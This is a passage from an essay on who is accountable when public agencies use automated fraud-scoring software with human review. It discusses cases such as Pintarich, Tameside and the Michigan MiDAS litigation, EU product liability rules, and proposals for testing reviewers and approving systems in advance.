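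The director can reduce the clerk's responsibility by taking away control the clerk would otherwise have had, as when the director cuts the time for each file to ninety seconds. A clerk's carelessness can also affect how we judge the director, but that depends on whether the director could have expected it. A director who gave clerks an hour per file, the records and proper training had good reason to expect them to look, while one who had seen them miss 46 of 50 planted errors did not.

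People may think of blame as a fixed sum because compensation works that way. A claimant who has lost £1,000 is owed £1,000, so the more one party pays, the less the others have to. Some of the experiments on blame also build in this idea. Participants in Avery's study and in the one by Nguyen and colleagues could not say that two parties were both entirely to blame.

Public attention is much closer to a fixed sum. If a legislative committee has two hours for a hearing and spends them asking why the clerk did not open the wage records, it has no time left to ask why the director chose a threshold of 80. Even if the clerk really was careless, the human reviewer can shield the director from questions in this way, though the director is just as responsible as before.

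## Holding agencies and vendors to account

A legislative committee can run out of time before it gets to the director, but a court has to answer the legal question a claimant raises. To hold anyone beyond the clerk to account, the claimant needs to raise a question about what the agency or the vendor did. Administrative law provides some of these questions because it concerns how a public body uses its powers. Claimants can sometimes bring constitutional or product liability claims against the company that built the software.

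### Whether anyone decided at all

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 that included estimated interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

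In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

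The third judge, Duncan Kerr, compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with an error and signs without checking. He thought such a letter would plainly be a decision, and that an agency should not be able to disown a decision by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this, given how much agencies now rely on automation.

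The majority's test might not help the warehouse worker in the invented benefits case. If the clerk confirmed her flag without thinking, she could argue that nobody decided to stop her benefit, so the agency had no power to stop it. But the clerk knows what "confirm" does, whereas the tax officer didn't know that the sentence about interest was in the letter. The majority did not say how much thought a decision needs, and a court might accept a second's worth. A legislature can also remove the argument by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr noted that an Australian law on business names already does this.

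Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, uses the case to ask whether traditional doctrines are still fit for purpose. The test is difficult for claimants because it depends on what a junior official was thinking. It does not cover the people who designed the template, and it let the tax office escape the consequences of its own letter because its officer had not been paying attention.

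### Whether the authority inquired enough

English law has a better test for this purpose, and it applies to the authority. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, because he doubted that the council could select pupils for them in time. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew that teachers had threatened not to help with the selection, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

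Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty of reasonable inquiry applies when an official relies on an AI system's recommendation. If the output materially influences the decision, the inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

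Huq's argument fills a gap in Britain's data-protection law. The safeguards for solely automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the system had a great deal of influence. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that many AI systems produce recommendations and leave the final decision to a person because the safeguards in the Data Protection Act 2018 applied only to decisions made without human intervention. The firm gives no figures to support this generalisation, but it is unusually direct evidence that legal safeguards influence where agencies put people. If Huq is right, an agency that arranges its system this way still has a duty to find out whether the system works, because the agency remains legally responsible whoever signs the decision.

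Courts apply the duty leniently. Huq explains that what to look into is mainly up to the authority, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A claimant can't win just by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants a more demanding standard where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more the system's reliability matters and the less rational it is to know nothing about it.

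The difference would matter to the warehouse worker. If the benefits agency never asked how often its flags were wrong, she has a good case on either view, since three quarters of them are wrong. But suppose the vendor supplied a test report claiming 95 per cent accuracy, and the agency's leaders read it and asked nothing more. A careful buyer would have checked how the software matched employers' names. A judge applying the lenient standard could well find that reading the report was enough, while a judge applying Craig's might not. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* describes a related risk for councils that buy systems from outside companies. A council that can't explain where its key inputs came from may struggle to show that it informed itself properly.

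English judges have refused to accept human review as a substitute for this kind of checking, although under a different duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The force argued that officers looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this did not discharge the force's own duty under equality law, and that the vendor's refusal, for commercial reasons, to disclose how it had trained the software did not discharge it either.

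A failure to inquire can be hard to prove in court. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, points out in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that judicial review normally involves no oral evidence, little expert evidence and no routine disclosure of documents. Judges expect the authority to explain itself candidly, but an authority that has never examined its own system can't explain it fully. Someone challenging an opaque system may need its code, experts to interpret it and a chance to question the other side's experts, all of which is slow and expensive. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, has acknowledged that judicial review may be poorly suited to automated decisions. It began a project on them in 2025, and HSF Kramer (2025) quotes its view that a coherent framework is "the most significant current challenge in public law".

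The remedy would also be modest if the worker won. A court would normally cancel the decision and tell the agency to make it again properly. The agency would then have to reconsider her benefit, and it may have to test the software for everyone else, but judicial review does not in itself bring compensation.

### The vendors of MiDAS in court

In 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo and other Michigan claimants sued both officials and vendors for compensation over MiDAS, the software that generated the unemployment fraud accusations against them. The state unemployment agency had demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Cahoo. The defendants included FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency and managed the project.

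In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, let the claimants' main claim against the officials continue. They argued that the agency had violated their constitutional right to due process by taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. The officials could not claim immunity merely because a computer had done something new, since courts had long required a hearing before an agency cuts off someone's benefits, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

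FAST and CSG then argued that the claimants had suffered no relevant injury because MiDAS had not decided their cases entirely by itself. The Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in December 2020 in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Staff who decided cases had applied the same "logic trees" as the software, and these required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer a questionnaire. Because the staff had to follow the same rules to the same result, their involvement could not protect claimants.

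The same ruling shows how unreliable an agency's account of human involvement can be. A witness for the agency had reviewed one claimant's file and concluded that an examiner made the fraud findings. But the records marked the steps involved as "batch", the label for an automatic change. The steps took several seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The court records that the consultant, CSG, had recommended averaging a claimant's earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. This practice was behind nearly three quarters of the reversals in the agency's later review. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It did advise against relying purely on automated decisions, and it proposed clearer questionnaires that the agency did not adopt. But under its written plan for human review, an examiner would need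 a manager's approval to disagree with the system, though not to agree with it. The same imbalance discourages overrides in Allegheny County and the Home Office.

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so the claimants also had to show that the companies had acted as part of the state. In January 2022 the Eastern District of Michigan, again in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, found that they had. The companies' employees worked beside the agency's staff, used state email addresses and reported informally to a state manager. The court left a jury to decide whether the companies had caused the claimants' losses. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST had helped to write the defective forms, and the claimants said they had never seen the forms.

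The district court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, which left four plaintiffs with different histories. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of the three judges gave immunity to the last two officials, one of whom had run the agency. The evidence showed that the agency had not cut off benefits the four were still receiving. It had issued fraud findings about past payments, given them 30 days to object, and taken money from them months or years later. No earlier case clearly forbade that procedure. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it would have ruled the same way if people had run every step of the process. The dissenting judge thought the harm was done when the agency issued the findings, and wanted a jury to hear the case.

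The claims against the vendors survived that ruling but never reached a jury. The four claimants dropped their suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). Both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the claimants had conceded it was not responsible, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. In the same month, a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement with the agency (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*).

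The case established that a vendor can be sued for its part in an unconstitutional benefits system, and that partial human involvement is not an automatic defence, but it did not establish that any vendor was liable. The loss of the class action and the difficulty of tracing a particular form to a particular loss weakened the case, while a clerk's signature had little effect. Another federal appeal court reached a similarly mixed result over a state payroll system. Its ruling, published by FindLaw, held that the private companies administering the system counted as part of the state, but that the worker suing them had not made out a due process claim.

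### What a contract can shift

FAST's contract with Michigan shows how an agency and a vendor can divide responsibility. According to the district court, FAST agreed to configure "almost all aspects" of MiDAS, train the agency's staff and produce templates for its letters. It also gave a warranty that the system would keep working as expected. The agency controlled the logic trees. A warranty of this kind doesn't cover faults in the agency's own rules. If a rule treats a failure to respond as fraud and the software applies it correctly, the vendor has kept its promise even though the system accuses honest people.

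Vendors can limit their liability further with a disclaimer, which narrows what they promise, or a cap on what they will pay. Suppose the invented benefits agency pays its vendor £400,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The software's name-matching fault leads to wrong demands against 3,000 people, and the agency has to pay each of them £1,000. It can recover at most £400,000 of the £3 million. If the contract also says the agency will check every output before acting on it, the vendor can argue that the clerks broke this term and that it owes nothing. The agency may even have to pay the vendor's lawyers if it has given the vendor an indemnity against claims about the agency's decisions. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, typically if a third party sues.

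This is the clearest way human review can act as a liability shield. It protects the vendor from the agency, so the loss falls on taxpayers rather than the clerk, who is not a party to the contract. The warehouse worker isn't a party either, so the cap doesn't by itself limit what the vendor might owe her. It may still help the vendor indirectly, by supporting an argument that the company sold only advice and took on no duty to claimants.

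An agency with enough bargaining power could instead require the vendor to disclose known faults, allow independent testing, and pay without a cap for errors in matching records, which no clerk can see. But *Cahoo* gives vendors a reason to keep their distance, because FAST and CSG were open to a constitutional claim after working so closely with the agency. A company that delivers the software with an on-screen warning and then leaves may be harder to sue, although its customers will understand the product less well.

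### Product liability in the European Union

In the EU, injured people will soon be able to sue software companies without proving that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either or both if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

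Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and someone else's act or omission does not reduce that liability, even if it contributed to the damage. A vendor sued under these rules therefore could not reduce what it owed by arguing that a clerk should have noticed the fault.

The warehouse worker would gain very little from this, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), harm to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely economic losses, such as a lost benefit, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they come with damage it does cover. These are the harms that fraud scores and risk scores usually cause. If the false accusation made her clinically depressed, she might have a claim, but she would still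 have to persuade a court that the fraud score lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect, a test poorly suited to a fraud score. The patients whom the Therac-25 overdosed would have a far stronger claim.

The directive also does not cover public decisions themselves, because a decision such as a demand for repayment is not a product. National law mostly determines whether a state must compensate someone for a wrong decision. An agency that has broken data-protection law may owe compensation under the GDPR, which does cover financial loss and distress.

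A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue over harm caused by someone's fault, including harm other than injury and property damage. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

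The withdrawal mainly hurt people whose cases no human had assessed. It removed less than it seems for decisions that a person had reviewed. The proposal's preamble said that there was no need to cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only given information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. This is true, but the act is the clerk's. A claimant might have replied that 15 minutes with a score and no records is not an "assessment". Without a ruling on that point, an agency or vendor could have escaped the new rules by adding a reviewer, which is the effect that Green's argument predicts.

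### Evidence and approval before use

Each of these routes is available only after the harm, and most depend on a claimant who has a lawyer and several years to pursue a case. Green proposes an earlier main check, which he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the system. Most current policies assume that a reviewer helps, but under Green's proposal an agency could not count its reviewers as a safeguard without evidence that their review works.

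The director of the invented benefits agency would start by examining the tool. Some of the questions are about purpose: whether a score should decide whose benefit stops, and whether "cases in which the agency recovered money" is an acceptable stand-in for fraud. Other questions need tests. The agency could run the software on a sample of old claims that staff had investigated fully and count the errors at each threshold. It should also count them separately for groups that might be affected more often, such as people with several jobs or people whose employers had changed names. This would probably have exposed the double-counting before anyone lost a benefit.

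The tool does help clerks find fraud. If they picked 800 claims at random each month, they would expect to find eight cases of fraud, whereas the 800 claims the software flags at a threshold of 90 include 400 cases.

The agency would next test the reviewers by giving clerks flags whose correct answers it knew, with the same screen, records and time they have on an ordinary day. Suppose that clerks with at least 40 minutes cancel 90 per cent of wrong flags, clerks with 15 minutes cancel 20 per cent, and both groups mistakenly cancel 5 per cent of correct ones. The director can then use these results to lay out the choices.

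| Arrangement | Minutes per flag | Fraud cases confirmed each month | Honest people who lose a benefit each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 90, five clerks | 52 | 380 | 40 |
| Threshold 80, five clerks | 15 | 665 | 1,680 |
| Threshold 80, 14 clerks | 42 | 665 | 210 |

The agency chose the system in the middle row, and it is hard to imagine anyone approving it after seeing these figures. The choice between the other two is closer. Hiring nine more clerks and lowering the threshold would catch 285 more people committing fraud each month but also wrongly stop the benefits of 170 more honest people. Testing cannot settle whether that is worth it, which is the best reason for Green's second stage. Legislators, claimants and advisers could also reject both arrangements, or insist that nobody loses a payment until an appeal is over.

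The file would be useful even if the approval turned out to be a mistake. It would record who knew what about the errors and when, which Thompson's approach to individual responsibility requires. In Australia, it took a Royal Commission to establish this. A claimant could also use the file to show that the agency had failed to inquire, or had known about a fault and carried on.

### Making the reviewer stronger

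Other proposals still rely mainly on the reviewer and try to improve the job. Gaube and colleagues, who offer a broad framework for this, define oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe, so an agency can't meet their standard by reporting that a person looked at every case.

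They also describe three increasingly demanding things that oversight can achieve. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices and corrects bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs as they are. A benefits agency needs at least error detection. A clerk who cancelled every flag would correct the mistaken ones but would also cancel the correct ones, and so would not achieve synergy.

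Their most practical suggestion is to spread the work over at least three layers. Clerks check single cases, other people can change the software, workload or procedures when a pattern of errors appears, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can order changes. The framework is a way to organise the task, and it isn't evidence that agencies that adopt it will catch more errors. But it makes the name-matching fault the responsibility of someone who could find it and someone who could compel the vendor to fix it, rather than the clerk.

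Four narrower remedies come up repeatedly: more time, better information, protection for staff who refuse to follow the system, and tests with planted errors. They address different problems, so more time and better information will not change much in offices like those in Poland, where staff expected trouble if they overruled the tool.

An agency should start by planting errors, because repeating the test with more time for clerks, and then with the payslips, can show which of the other remedies it needs. To find out whether clerks are afraid to disagree, the agency could ask each clerk to say anonymously whether a flag looks right before choosing "confirm" or "cancel". Clerks who say a flag is wrong and then confirm it have already spotted the error, so they don't need more training.

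The results are a better guide to the procedure than to any individual clerk. If five clerks together catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. Each clerk sees only ten of the errors, so even if all five would catch 90 per cent in the long run, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one catches seven or fewer through bad luck. Disciplining that clerk would create another moral crumple zone, which the test is meant to prevent. Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted cases, so the agency would have to build them from real files and keep changing them.

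Staff who refuse to confirm an algorithm's flag need more protection than a sentence in the handbook. Besides asking clerks for reasons whether they confirm or cancel a flag, an agency could have a second clerk recheck equal numbers of each decision. It could also stop counting overrides against staff and pause the claimant's repayment while a dispute is open. Objections also have to reach someone who is obliged to act on them, unlike the senior officials who heard Colleen Taylor's concerns about Robodebt.

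These remedies suit different systems. Caseworkers who may know something that no database contains deserve the time and freedom to use it. An averaging rule that is wrong in principle should be abolished rather than left to reviewers, however well equipped they are, and only the kind of scrutiny that Green proposes is aimed at abolishing such rules.

### Cost, participation and paper approval

An obvious objection to these measures is their expense. In the invented example, the nine additional clerks would cost £360,000 a year, at £40,000 each. At a threshold of 80, they would prevent 1,470 wrongful stoppages a month, or 17,640 a year, at about £20 each. Dealing with a single appeal would surely cost more. Real agencies can make the same comparison but seldom publish it. Evaluation is a heavier burden for a small council, which might have only a few hundred cases to learn from. Councils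 that buy the same product could share tests of the software, but each would have to test its own reviewers, since workload and management differ from office to office.

Public participation may be the weakest part of Green's plan. People whom an agency suspects of fraud are unlikely to attend a hearing about its software, and most future victims don't yet know they will be affected. The agency and vendor will know more about the software than anyone else at the hearing. Welfare advisers and appeal judges could supply some of the missing knowledge because they see the errors early. Steve Gray was complaining about Michigan's system in 2015, while the agency was still using it. But a hearing is of little value if a legislature with a budget to balance wants the savings and the people at risk have few votes.

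Approval can also become a formality. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention averaging. American agencies already have to assess high-impact AI, but they decide which systems count. A body that receives a 200-page assessment every week may start approving them without much scrutiny, like the clerk with 28 flags a day. Its approval would then protect the agency from blame better than the clerk's did, since "the legislature approved it" is a stronger defense for a director than blaming junior staff. Approvals that expire after a year or two would help, as would independent testers who report directly to the approving body. Even a careless legislature has the power to refuse, which many reviewers lack.

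The last danger is that agencies will drop human review altogether, since the cheapest option for a director who can't prove that clerks catch errors is to remove the clerks and keep the software. Britain's new law makes this easier for decisions that use no sensitive data. Michigan's experience suggests that removing reviewers could be worse than keeping flawed ones, because MiDAS had a much higher error rate without human review, though the cases may have differed. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

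Green's proposal does not permit that reply if the approving body applies it properly. The agency has to justify the whole arrangement it intends to use, so if it can't prove that the clerks help, it has to justify using the software without them. At a threshold of 80, the benefits software would wrongly stop 2,100 people's payments every month. If the body let the agency remove the clerks and keep that threshold, it would be approving those errors.
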